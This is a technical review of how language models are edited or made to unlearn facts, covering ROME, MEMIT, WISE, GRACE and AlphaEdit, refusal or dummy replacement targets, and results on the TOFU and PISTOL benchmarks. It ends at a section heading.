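# Self-generated replacement targets for knowledge unlearning and model editing

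## How facts are edited or removed in a language model

A large language model learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Others are private, copyrighted or dangerous if misused, and privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted. Retraining the model without the offending text would solve these problems, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Model editing and unlearning are two cheaper families of methods that alter the trained model instead. Model editing changes what the model answers about a chosen fact, while unlearning makes the model behave as if it had never learned chosen information.

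Most of these methods train the model towards a new answer, called the replacement target. Someone correcting a fact already has this answer, but someone removing a fact needs to find one, and one option is to have the model write it.

### What should change and what should stay

The standard definition of editing comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*. Write the model as a function $f_\theta$ that takes a prompt $x$ and returns an answer, with $\theta$ for its weights. An edit request is a pair: a prompt $x_e$ and the answer $y_e$ that the model should now give. Around the request lies a scope $I(x_e, y_e)$, which holds the prompt itself and its rephrasings. Everything unrelated falls in $O(x_e, y_e)$. With $\theta'$ for the weights after the edit, two conditions should hold:

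$$f_{\theta'}(x) = y_e \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } I, \qquad f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } O$$

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing a model's completion of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" from "basketball" to "baseball". The edit has *reliability* if the model now completes that prompt with "baseball". It has *generalization* if the model also gives the new answer to "What sport does he play professionally?" It has *locality* if answers about Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson don't change. Yao and colleagues measure locality against the unedited model's answers, not the truth, so if the original model was wrong about Bryant, the edited model should give the same wrong answer. Meng and colleagues also check fluency, because an edited model may produce the right word but repeat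 it, as in "baseball baseball baseball".

Unlearning starts from two sets of questions. The *forget set* holds those whose answers should disappear, and the *retain set* those whose answers should stay. The ideal result, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, put it, is a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. For a large model nobody can afford to build that comparison. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore settle for a working goal: the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should keep everything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, write the goal in the same form as an edit. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $y$ for the old answer,

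$$f_{\theta'}(x) \begin{cases} \neq y & \text{if } x \text{ is in the forget set} \\ = f_{\theta_0}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two definitions differ in one symbol. Editing specifies the answer the model should give. Unlearning only excludes one answer, so any other string of words satisfies the definition, including nonsense or a paraphrase of the answer being removed.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

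A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens and passes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and then a feed-forward module (also called an "MLP") adds the result of processing each token separately. The feed-forward module has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) noted that this structure is almost identical to a key-value memory, and conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the input and its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

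Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a coarser view, and locate-and-edit methods have kept it. They treat the whole second matrix, $W$, as one associative memory. The vector that enters $W$ is the key $k$, and the vector that comes out is the value, $Wk$. A key stands for a subject, here Michael Jordan, and the value carries what the model recalls about him, basketball included. (Attention modules have keys and values of their own, which are unrelated.)

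"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses a procedure called causal tracing to find which layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, matter for recalling facts. The model first processed 1,000 factual prompts normally, then again with noise added to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The procedure then kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value, to measure how much of the probability came back. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the contribution of the feed-forward modules peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall a subject's properties once the model has processed the full name, and that attention in higher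 layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt, where the answer appears.

It is less clear how far tracing should guide editing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between what causal localization finds and how edits behave. The general location of an edit does seem to matter, though. Meng and colleagues got considerably worse results when they tried making their mass edits in late feed-forward layers or attention modules.

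### ROME: one fact, one layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), introduced in the causal tracing paper, uses the tracing results to choose one middle layer and changes that layer's matrix $W$ in three steps.

The editor first computes a key $k_*$ for "Michael Jordan" by feeding the model short random texts that end in the name, recording the vector that enters $W$ at the name's last token in each text, and averaging these vectors. The averaging matters because the vector changes with the text before the name.

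The editor next finds the value, a vector $v_*$ that the layer should return at that token after the edit. It keeps all weights frozen and uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model predict "baseball" when substituted for the layer's output. A second term in the search objective keeps the model's continuations of "Michael Jordan is a" close to the originals, so that changing his sport does not also change the rest of his identity.

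The last step writes the pair into the matrix. ROME looks for the new matrix $\hat W$ that disturbs the existing memories least while returning exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\| \ \text{ such that } \ \hat W k_* = v_*, \qquad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here $K$ and $V$ hold the old keys and values, and $C = KK^{\top}$ describes which directions the old keys use. Nobody has a list of everything the model learned, so the editor estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the desired value and the value $W$ currently returns. This report calls that difference the *value error*, though most papers call it the residual. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column times a single row.

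### MEMIT: many facts in one calculation

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, takes thousands together, which is *batch editing*; *sequential editing* applies edits one after another to the already edited model. An exact constraint for each of thousands of facts would probably produce contradictions or severe damage, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, so MEMIT asks only for a good compromise. It minimises one sum of squared errors over old and new associations alike:

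$$W_1 = \arg\min_{\hat W}\left(\sum_{\text{old}} \|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2 + \sum_{\text{new}} \|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the value that key $k_i$ should retrieve. If one assumes that the original matrix $W_0$ was already the best fit for the old associations, the old values drop out of the algebra, and the change to the weights has a closed form:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

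Each column of $K_1$ is the key for one new fact, such as Jordan's. $M_1$ holds the wanted values for those keys, and $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ holds the differences between the wanted values and the current ones. Jordan's column of $R$ is the difference between a value that yields "baseball" and the one that now yields "basketball". $C_0$ represents all the knowledge to be preserved. It is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how much old knowledge counts relative to new. The inverse makes the change smaller in directions that many other keys share.

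Suppose Jordan's is the only edit. Let $r$ be his value error and let $a = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$, which is large when his key points in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses. The edited matrix then returns $W_0k + \frac{a}{1+a}\,r$ for Jordan, so the edit closes a fraction $a/(1+a)$ of the gap, whereas ROME would close all of it. For Kobe Bryant, with key $k'$, the output moves by $\frac{k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k'}{1+a}\,r$, which is small if the two keys overlap little. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks $a$ and weakens the edit. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that locality and fluency rose with $\lambda$ while reliability and generalization fell. The best balance was around $\lambda = 10^4$.

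MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, since large changes in one place tend to do more harm. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. The editor first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model produce "baseball". It then starts at layer 3, using one sixth of the gap between the current and target hidden states at layer 8 as that layer's value error. The editor applies the formula, runs the model again to measure the remaining gap, gives layer 4 a fifth of it, and continues until layer 8 receives whatever remains.

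*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, preserving old associations while memorising new ones. ROME treats memorisation as an exact constraint, while MEMIT minimises a squared error. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put separate weights on preservation and memorisation. Infinite weight on the new facts gives ROME, and infinite weight on the old ones gives AlphaEdit, a later method. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent its family of methods.

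The compromise worked at scale. With 10,000 invented facts edited into GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of rephrasings. On questions about neighbouring subjects, the share on which the model preferred the correct answer fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME scored 50.2% on the edited prompts, but it had to apply its edits one by one, so the comparison is partly between batch and sequential editing. The 98.9% also slightly overstates success, because "baseball" only has to be more probable than "basketball", not the most probable answer overall. Plain fine-tuning scored 99.4% on the same measure even though its generated text became incoherent, so reliability alone is not enough to judge an edit.

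Storing a fact under a name causes two problems. First, an edit often fails when the question uses another name for the subject. When Yao and colleagues replaced the subject with an alias or synonym, GPT-J gave the edited answer in 37.4% of cases after ROME and 27.7% after MEMIT, presumably because a different name produces a different key. Second, two edits to the same subject can conflict. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) notes that the key depends only on the subject and the text before it, so an edit to Jordan's sport and an edit to his birthplace can have the same key but different values. Least squares can then only find a compromise between the two values. Requests to forget a person are likely to cause this conflict, since they consist of many questions about one name.

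### Unlearning as an edit towards a refusal

The new answer in these formulas does not have to be a fact. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li et al.) replaces $y_e$ with a *refusal target*, a sentence that says the model does not know. In the Jordan example, the search for $v_*$ then raises the probability of "I don't know" instead of "baseball", and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. The measures used for editing also apply to unlearning. Reliability is success on the forget set, generalization is success on its rephrasings, and locality is an intact retain set.

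Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, reach the same point from the side of optimization. They write both tasks as

$$\min_{\theta'} \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R(\theta', \theta)$$

The first term pulls the answers in scope towards a target distribution, the second penalises drift on everything else, and the third (an $R$ unrelated to MEMIT's) keeps the weights near their old values. The target distribution encodes the correction for an edit, while for unlearning it is "neutral", with no preference for the old fact. A neutral distribution over possible answers still has to be specified, though, and in their experiments Luo and colleagues had the unlearning method redirect the model to a rewritten fact.

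Li and colleagues argue that a refusal can count as forgetting because an unlearned model should behave as the original does on questions it has never seen, and chat models are usually trained to admit ignorance on such questions. The argument is reasonable for these models but not conclusive, since a model trained without the sentence about Jordan's sport might well guess, and might guess basketball. Using a refusal as the target therefore reflects a judgment about good behaviour as much as an attempt to reconstruct what the retrained model would say.

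### Who supplies the new answer

Qiu and colleagues observe that editing works towards a known target, while unlearning need not replace what it removes. This creates a practical difficulty for unlearning methods that train the model towards an answer, because they need a source for that answer.

The replacement that takes the least effort is a fixed phrase such as "I don't know", repeated for every question. Another option is a wrong but sensible answer, such as a different sport for Jordan. Such answers leave the model asserting something false, and Zhang and colleagues note that they have to be hand-crafted. A stronger model can also write the replacements. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 write vague answers, then trained the much smaller Llama-2-7b-chat on them. Finally, the model to be changed can produce its own replacements. These can be text, as when Li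 and colleagues show the model instructions and examples and ask for a refusal that fits each question, or they can be the model's behaviour when its prompt contains extra instructions.

Xu and colleagues' criteria for a good replacement apply wherever the replacement comes from. It must contain none of the information being removed, address the question, and introduce no new sensitive content. When asked how fans can contact Priya Gupta, their ideal model mentions "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of reciting her email address or producing gibberish. A stock "I don't know" easily meets the first and third criteria but barely addresses the question.

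### Training away from the old answer

One can also try to do without a replacement. Ordinary training is gradient descent on a loss, meaning that each step adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. *Gradient ascent* runs the procedure backwards on the forget set, in the hope of reverting what the model learned from it. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

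where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the old answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, averaged over the forget set. The method needs only the data to be forgotten, and many unlearning methods build on it.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because its loss goes to minus infinity as the probability of "basketball" approaches zero. Suppose the model picks a one-word answer by giving each word a score and converting the scores into probabilities $p_j$ that sum to one. A step of size $\eta$ that acts directly on the scores lowers the score of "basketball" by $\eta(1 - p_{\text{basketball}})$. This decrease is small while the model is confident in the answer, but it grows to nearly $\eta$ as the answer's probability approaches zero, and it stays there. In normal training, by contrast, the steps shrink as the model learns the right answer. Zhang and colleagues make this argument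 for a simple classifier and blame the persistently large steps for what they call catastrophic collapse. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, gradient ascent quickly reduced their model's general usefulness to zero, and the quality of forgetting improved only briefly before it dropped too.

The damage from unlearning is easy to see in a model's output. In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), the small model OPT-1.3B continued Harry Potter passages after gradient ascent by repeating the word "Harry". In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model replied "always always always" when asked about the professions of a fictitious author's parents, and the usual metrics scored this as perfect forgetting. The damage can extend to facts the model was meant to keep. In *Editing as Unlearning*, gradient ascent on 40 questions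 about real-world facts reduced the overlap with correct answers to 0.00 on both the forget set and the retain set, in both Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Performance on the retain set does not always collapse, however. The Llama model still scored 0.69 there in the test on synthetic contracts it had recently been fine-tuned on.

A gentler loss helps with the runaway steps. Zhang and colleagues' Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) minimises

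$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The added 1 gives the loss a floor at zero, so the push fades for answers the model has already lost. Zhang and colleagues prove that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.

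But NPO still has no replacement target, so the probability taken from the old answer moves to whichever other answers the model already favors. In the one-word example, the same ascent step that lowers "basketball" raises every other word $j$ by $\eta p_j$, so the most likely alternative gains most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which probability moves from unlikely answers to the most likely one. In a language model, the most likely alternative is often the same fact in other words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example in which the original model said that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO lowered the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the unlearned model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." A survey from July 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, also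 warns that when either loss appears to succeed, it may have only redistributed probability without removing the knowledge.

Several methods reintroduce a target. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds safe answers to the loss to give the optimisation a target. The method in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* also suppresses the answers the model would otherwise give with most confidence, so it uses the model's own output as examples to avoid. ReLearn drops gradient ascent and trains only towards new answers. On TOFU, it achieved a forgetting rate of 0.81 and kept 0.98 of the retained knowledge. Gradient ascent forgot everything in the forget set but kept only 0.22 of the retained knowledge, even when combined with ordinary training on the retain set. ReLearn's replies were also fluent, unlike those from gradient ascent. The replacement answers do not account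 for the whole gap in scores, since ReLearn also trains on reworded questions and general chat data.

So the replacement matters, and the first question is where to get it, in particular whether refusals generated by the model itself work better than a stock phrase. The second is how many edits a model can undergo before editing fails. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both fail after about 2,000 sequential edits, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still works. The third is whether a model that outputs "I don't know" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays has had "basketball" removed from its weights or only blocked from its output.

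## Benchmark tests of editing methods used for unlearning

Researchers can test whether an editor makes a model forget by giving the editor a prewritten refusal as the replacement answer and running it on an unlearning benchmark. Li and colleagues tested five editors this way. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested three editors with three kinds of replacement answer. Both groups took their editors from EasyEdit, a shared code library, and used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some editors removed the chosen answers with little visible damage, but the ranking changed with the model, the data and the score. The two groups got opposite results for one editor, WISE.

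### The questions and the main score

Li and colleagues wanted to compare knowledge from pretraining, a model's original training on a large body of text, with knowledge from later fine-tuning. For pretraining, they used 217 questions about real authors and world facts, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The questions come from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of invented authors, where they test whether a model still knows real facts after it forgets invented ones. Li and colleagues instead made the models forget 40 of the real facts.

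For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used PISTOL, a dataset of invented contracts. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, filled in contract templates with random names such as "Empblq LLC", so no model could have learned the facts before. Each contract has 20 attributes, with one question for each, and the version in this test has 400 questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models until they answered all 400 correctly, then made them unlearn the answers to 20.

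The main score is *ROUGE-1 recall*, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply. If the correct answer is "Jane Austen", the reply "The author is Jane Austen" scores 1 and "I don't have an answer to that" scores 0. A good method has a low score on the forget set and a high one on the retain set. Li and colleagues also combine the two as

$$1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}} + \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}}$$

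The ideal value is 2. A model that forgets nothing and a model that can no longer answer anything both score about 1.

ROUGE-1 suits short answers like PISTOL's. TOFU's answers about invented authors are full sentences, so a model can match some of the words without knowing the fact. In Hossain and Kagal's results, a model retrained without the forgotten authors still scored 0.41 on a close variant of ROUGE-1. For long answers, a score of 0.4 is therefore closer to the retrained model's than a score of zero.

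### WISE and GRACE

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit overwrite a weight matrix. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that restricts each update to directions the preserved knowledge does not use. WISE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits separately.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) presents GRACE, a method that adds a lookup table called a codebook to one layer of a model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that an edited prompt produces just before the layer, and the value is a vector that leads the model to the new answer. For each incoming prompt, GRACE finds the key nearest to the prompt's hidden state. If the hidden state lies within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output at the prompt's last token with the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as before. When a new edit lands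 close to an old key, GRACE widens the old key's radius if both edits have the same target answer. If the targets differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

This design protects unrelated facts well, but a rephrased question often falls outside every radius. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Llama-2-7B. After 100 edits, GRACE gave the new answer to 96% of the edited questions but only 15% of their rephrasings.

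Their own method, WISE, copies the second feed-forward matrix of one layer and trains only the copy. The copy $W'$ is the *side memory*, and the untouched original $W$ is the main memory. A router chooses between them by measuring how far apart their outputs are for the prompt $x$:

$$\Delta(x) = \|a(x)\,(W' - W)\|_2$$

Here $a(x)$ is the vector that enters the matrix. Training makes $\Delta$ large for edited prompts and small for unrelated ones, and WISE keeps the smallest value it saw among the edited prompts as a threshold. A prompt above the threshold goes through the side memory, and all others go through the main memory. To stop edits from interfering with each other, WISE also splits them into groups, trains each group on a random part of the copy's weights, and merges the results. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, WISE still reached 0.77 for reliability, 0.72 for generalization and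 1.00 for locality. (Zexi Li is a joint first author of both WISE and the comparison that follows.)

### Results on real-world facts

Li and colleagues gave each editor a random sentence from a stock set of "I don't know" replies as its target. They compared the editors with four unlearning methods. The first was plain gradient ascent. The second, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set. The third, KL minimisation, instead adds a penalty when the model's predictions on the retain set drift from the original model's. The fourth is called direct preference optimization (DPO), but the loss Li and colleagues give for it only trains the model towards "I don't know" on the forget set and towards the correct answers on the retain set.

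The table shows ROUGE-1 on the forget set, then on the retain set, with 40 world facts or 20 contract questions to forget.

| Method | World facts, Llama2-7B | World facts, Mistral-7B | Contracts, Llama2-7B | Contracts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
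| KL minimisation | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | – | 0.00 / 0.00 | – |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

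Llama2-7B scored 0.82 on the world facts before unlearning. AlphaEdit lowered the forget score to 0.08 and scored 0.69 on the retain set, the best combined result for that model. WISE had a higher retain score (0.76), but its forget score was also higher (0.28). DPO trains the model towards the same kind of refusal as AlphaEdit but did worse than both methods, so the choice of target can't explain AlphaEdit's lead over DPO.

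ROME and MEMIT ruined the model, which is surprising for MEMIT because it can handle thousands of facts in one batch. Wang and colleagues found that with 100 edits on Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's reliability was 0.02 when it applied them one at a time and 0.76 when it applied them in batches. MEMIT's collapse after 40 refusals looks like the one-at-a-time case.

A low forget score shows that the old answer is gone, but not that the refusal has replaced it. When Li and colleagues tested Llama2-7B with a question about *Pride and Prejudice*, it replied "I don't have an answer to that" after editing with WISE and "204 years ago" after editing with AlphaEdit. Both replies score a perfect 0, but only WISE produced its target refusal. After gradient difference, the model's reply about the author's birthplace still named Jane Austen, so the method had not removed the old answer.

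After GPT-4 rephrased the 40 questions, Llama2-7B forgot less under every method that had left it usable. The forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14 with AlphaEdit, from 0.28 to 0.46 with WISE, and from 0.36 to 0.52 with DPO. With GRACE it reached 0.80, almost the score of the unedited model, as one would expect, because GRACE recognises prompts by their closeness to stored ones. It is harder to explain why the model barely forgot on the original questions with GRACE, which had stored their keys.

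Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit perform well in all settings and beat the unlearning methods on pretrained knowledge. Their results support this for Llama2-7B with 40 facts, but not in general. On Mistral-7B, WISE lost most of the knowledge in the retain set, and gradient difference had a better combined score than AlphaEdit (1.52 against 1.40). Gradient difference also scored higher on Llama2-7B when the forget set grew to 60 facts (1.64 against 1.58).

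None of the four methods tested on the newer Llama3.1-8B made it forget reliably. With 40 facts to forget, AlphaEdit still left a forget score of 0.52, with 0.85 on the retain set. WISE scored 0.37 and 0.59, and DPO 0.45 and 0.62. Gradient difference had almost no effect, with scores of 0.97 and 0.94. If results change this much between two models of similar size, they are weak evidence about the far larger models now in use.

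Tuning may explain some of these differences. Qiu, Shen and colleagues found that all the unlearning methods they tried were highly sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step), and they tuned it for each method and model. Li and colleagues took their learning rates for unlearning from that work on contracts and mostly kept EasyEdit's default settings for the editors. Gradient difference may therefore have failed on Llama3.1-8B only because the learning rate was too low for that model. These settings may also have given the unlearning methods an advantage on contracts and a disadvantage on world facts.

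### Results on invented contracts

On the contracts, AlphaEdit made Llama2-7B forget the 20 answers but also most of the others. The model's retain score fell from 1.00 to 0.25, and to 0.01 when Li and colleagues doubled the forget set to 40 questions. WISE kept this model's retain score at 0.94 but left its forget score at 0.68, where lower is better. DPO did best with 20 questions, with a forget score of 0.18 and a retain score of 0.86, but with 40 its retain score also dropped to 0.01. Gradient difference was steadier, with a forget score of 0.22 and a retain score of 0.80 at 40 questions.

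Li and colleagues suggest that editors do better on world facts because pretraining and fine-tuning store knowledge differently. Another possible explanation is that AlphaEdit uses a sample of ordinary text to determine what to preserve, and that text contains no invented contracts. Li and colleagues also cut the sample to 1,000 to save computation. Consistent with this explanation, Llama2-7B still scored 0.73 on world facts after AlphaEdit erased its knowledge of the contracts. But the same 40 edits reduced Mistral-7B's score on world facts to 0.02, so the sample did not reliably protect even ordinary knowledge.

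The contracts are also hard to separate from each other, since they share templates and often companies. Qiu, Shen and colleagues designed PISTOL to study this. They measured the distance from perfect unlearning with a *deviation score*, where lower is better:

$$100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1-\text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

One test compared two contracts that company A had signed, one with company B, which had seven contracts in all, and one with company C, which had far fewer connections. For gradient difference on Llama2-7B, the deviation score was 65.6 for the contract with B and 29.4 for the one with C. For DPO, the gap was smaller, at 31.6 against 25.1. Real people and companies also have many connections, so a request to forget one of them may be closer to the harder case, the contract with B.

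Most of these tests remove very little information. Li and colleagues removed at most 100 world facts, and *TULIP* (September 2026) still uses PISTOL to remove one contract with 20 questions. A method that passes at this scale could fail when asked to remove thousands of facts.

### The reported probability of the correct answer

ROUGE-1 scores only the model's reply. A model might stop giving an answer but still assign it a high probability, which Maini and colleagues call an "illusion of forgetting". Li and colleagues also report the probability of the correct answer, which should detect this. For the world facts that Llama2-7B was meant to forget, this probability was 0.35 with both GRACE, which caused little forgetting, and AlphaEdit, which removed nearly all the answers.

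Despite its name, the column can't be measuring the average probability of the correct answers. The equal numbers therefore don't show that AlphaEdit changed the model's replies without making the old answers any less likely. MEMIT scored 0.82 in this column, the highest value for this model. If 0.82 were an average probability, at least 64% of the correct answers would have a probability above one half. Li and colleagues generated replies by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. It would reproduce any answer with a probability above one half, because each token of that answer would be more likely than all the alternatives together. MEMIT's ROUGE-1 score would then have been at least 0.64, but it was 0.02.

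In the preprint's appendix, Li and colleagues describe the measure as the likelihood of a correct answer, but their formula uses an answer that the model itself generates. A broken model that repeats one word can be very confident about the next repetition, which would explain why ruined models score highest (gradient ascent had 0.59). If the scores were computed with this formula, the column measures the model's confidence in its own reply and carries no information about the old answer.

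Another of their measures, how often the correct tokens are among the model's 100 most likely ones, does separate the two editors. On the forgotten facts, GRACE scored 22% and AlphaEdit 5%. Some of that gap reflects general damage, since AlphaEdit also scored lower on the retain set, with 15% to GRACE's 26%. Even a sound measure of this kind would only describe the model's output for one prompt, and the fact could still be in the weights and come out in response to another.

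### A dummy word, a wrong answer or an avoidant answer

Hossain and Kagal varied the replacement answer. They started with a Llama-2-7B model that had learned TOFU's 200 invented authors and edited all 400 questions about 20 of them. They used three targets:

- **Dummy:** the single word "dummy", which earlier work had found more effective with ROME than "I don't know".
- **Wrong answer:** a false answer from TOFU itself. For example, a historical novelist becomes a science fiction writer.
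- **Avoidant answer:** a reply by GPT-4 that admits ignorance and offers something related. Asked for a book by the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, it has no information but mentions *Pride and Prejudice*.

Besides ROME and WISE, they tested In-Context Knowledge Editing (IKE), which changes only the prompt. IKE puts the new fact and three kinds of examples before the question. "Copy" examples state a new fact and repeat it, "update" examples give the new answer to a rephrased question, and "retain" examples show an unrelated fact staying the same. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why retain examples matter with a case in which a variant of IKE without them changed an unrelated answer.

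TOFU has two main scores, and both use the *truth ratio*. For a question $q$, it compares how likely the model finds wrong answers and the right one:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The $\hat a_i$ are five wrong answers, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and the exponents correct for length. The ratio is low if the model knows the fact. *Forget quality* compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with those of a reference model trained only on the retain set. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two distributions and gives a p-value. If the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, the test has found no significant difference between the models' ratios.

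*Model utility* measures how much knowledge the model retains after unlearning. It is the harmonic mean of nine values, which are ROUGE, the probability of the correct answer and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on retained authors, real authors and world facts. The mean falls close to zero if any of the values does. Maini and colleagues intended model utility to be read together with forget quality, because a model that outputs gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers and so get a high forget quality.

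The table shows Hossain and Kagal's results as forget quality, then model utility. The reference model has a utility of 0.614.

| Target | ROME | IKE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 0.121 / 0.153 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ / 0.338 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ / 0.610 |
| Wrong answer | no score | 0.249 / 0.473 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.603 |
| Avoidant answer | no score | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ / 0.452 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ / 0.612 |

Only two combinations, ROME with "dummy" and IKE with wrong answers, passed the forgetting test. None of the four unlearning methods Hossain and Kagal used for comparison came near the threshold, though gradient difference kept a utility of 0.589.

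ROME's pass is weak evidence of successful unlearning, because a model that has lost most of its knowledge of all the authors can resemble one that was never trained on 20 of them. When asked about a forgotten author, the edited model just repeated "dummy". Its ROUGE score on the authors it was supposed to retain was 0.09, compared with 0.98 for the reference model.

With the other targets, ROME failed. It produced strings such as "the the elements, elements the", and for many questions no output at all, so Hossain and Kagal could not compute the scores. They attribute the failure to the complexity of the targets and the number of edits. But "dummy" is both shorter than the other targets and the same for all 400 questions, while the others differ from question to question. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and edits that assign different values to the same subject conflict, so the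 experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having many different targets.

IKE's pass has a different weakness. Hossain and Kagal took the wrong answers from TOFU's false answers, which the benchmark also uses to calculate the truth ratio. Teaching the model one of these answers directly raises the ratio's numerator, which makes the model look more like one that never knew the truth. WISE also had its best forget quality with this target, as expected if the overlap helps. A fairer test would use false answers from outside the benchmark.

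The best target still depends on the editor. IKE did worst with "dummy". Its ROUGE score on real authors was 0.16, compared with 0.48 with a wrong answer, so the word probably spilled over into unrelated replies. Reliability, a standard editing measure, also varied with the target for ROME and WISE. ROME scored 0.99 with "dummy", 0.05 with wrong answers and 0.09 with avoidant ones. WISE scored 0.10 with "dummy", 0.61 with wrong answers and 0.88 with avoidant ones. IKE scored close to 1 with all three.

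### Why the results for WISE disagree

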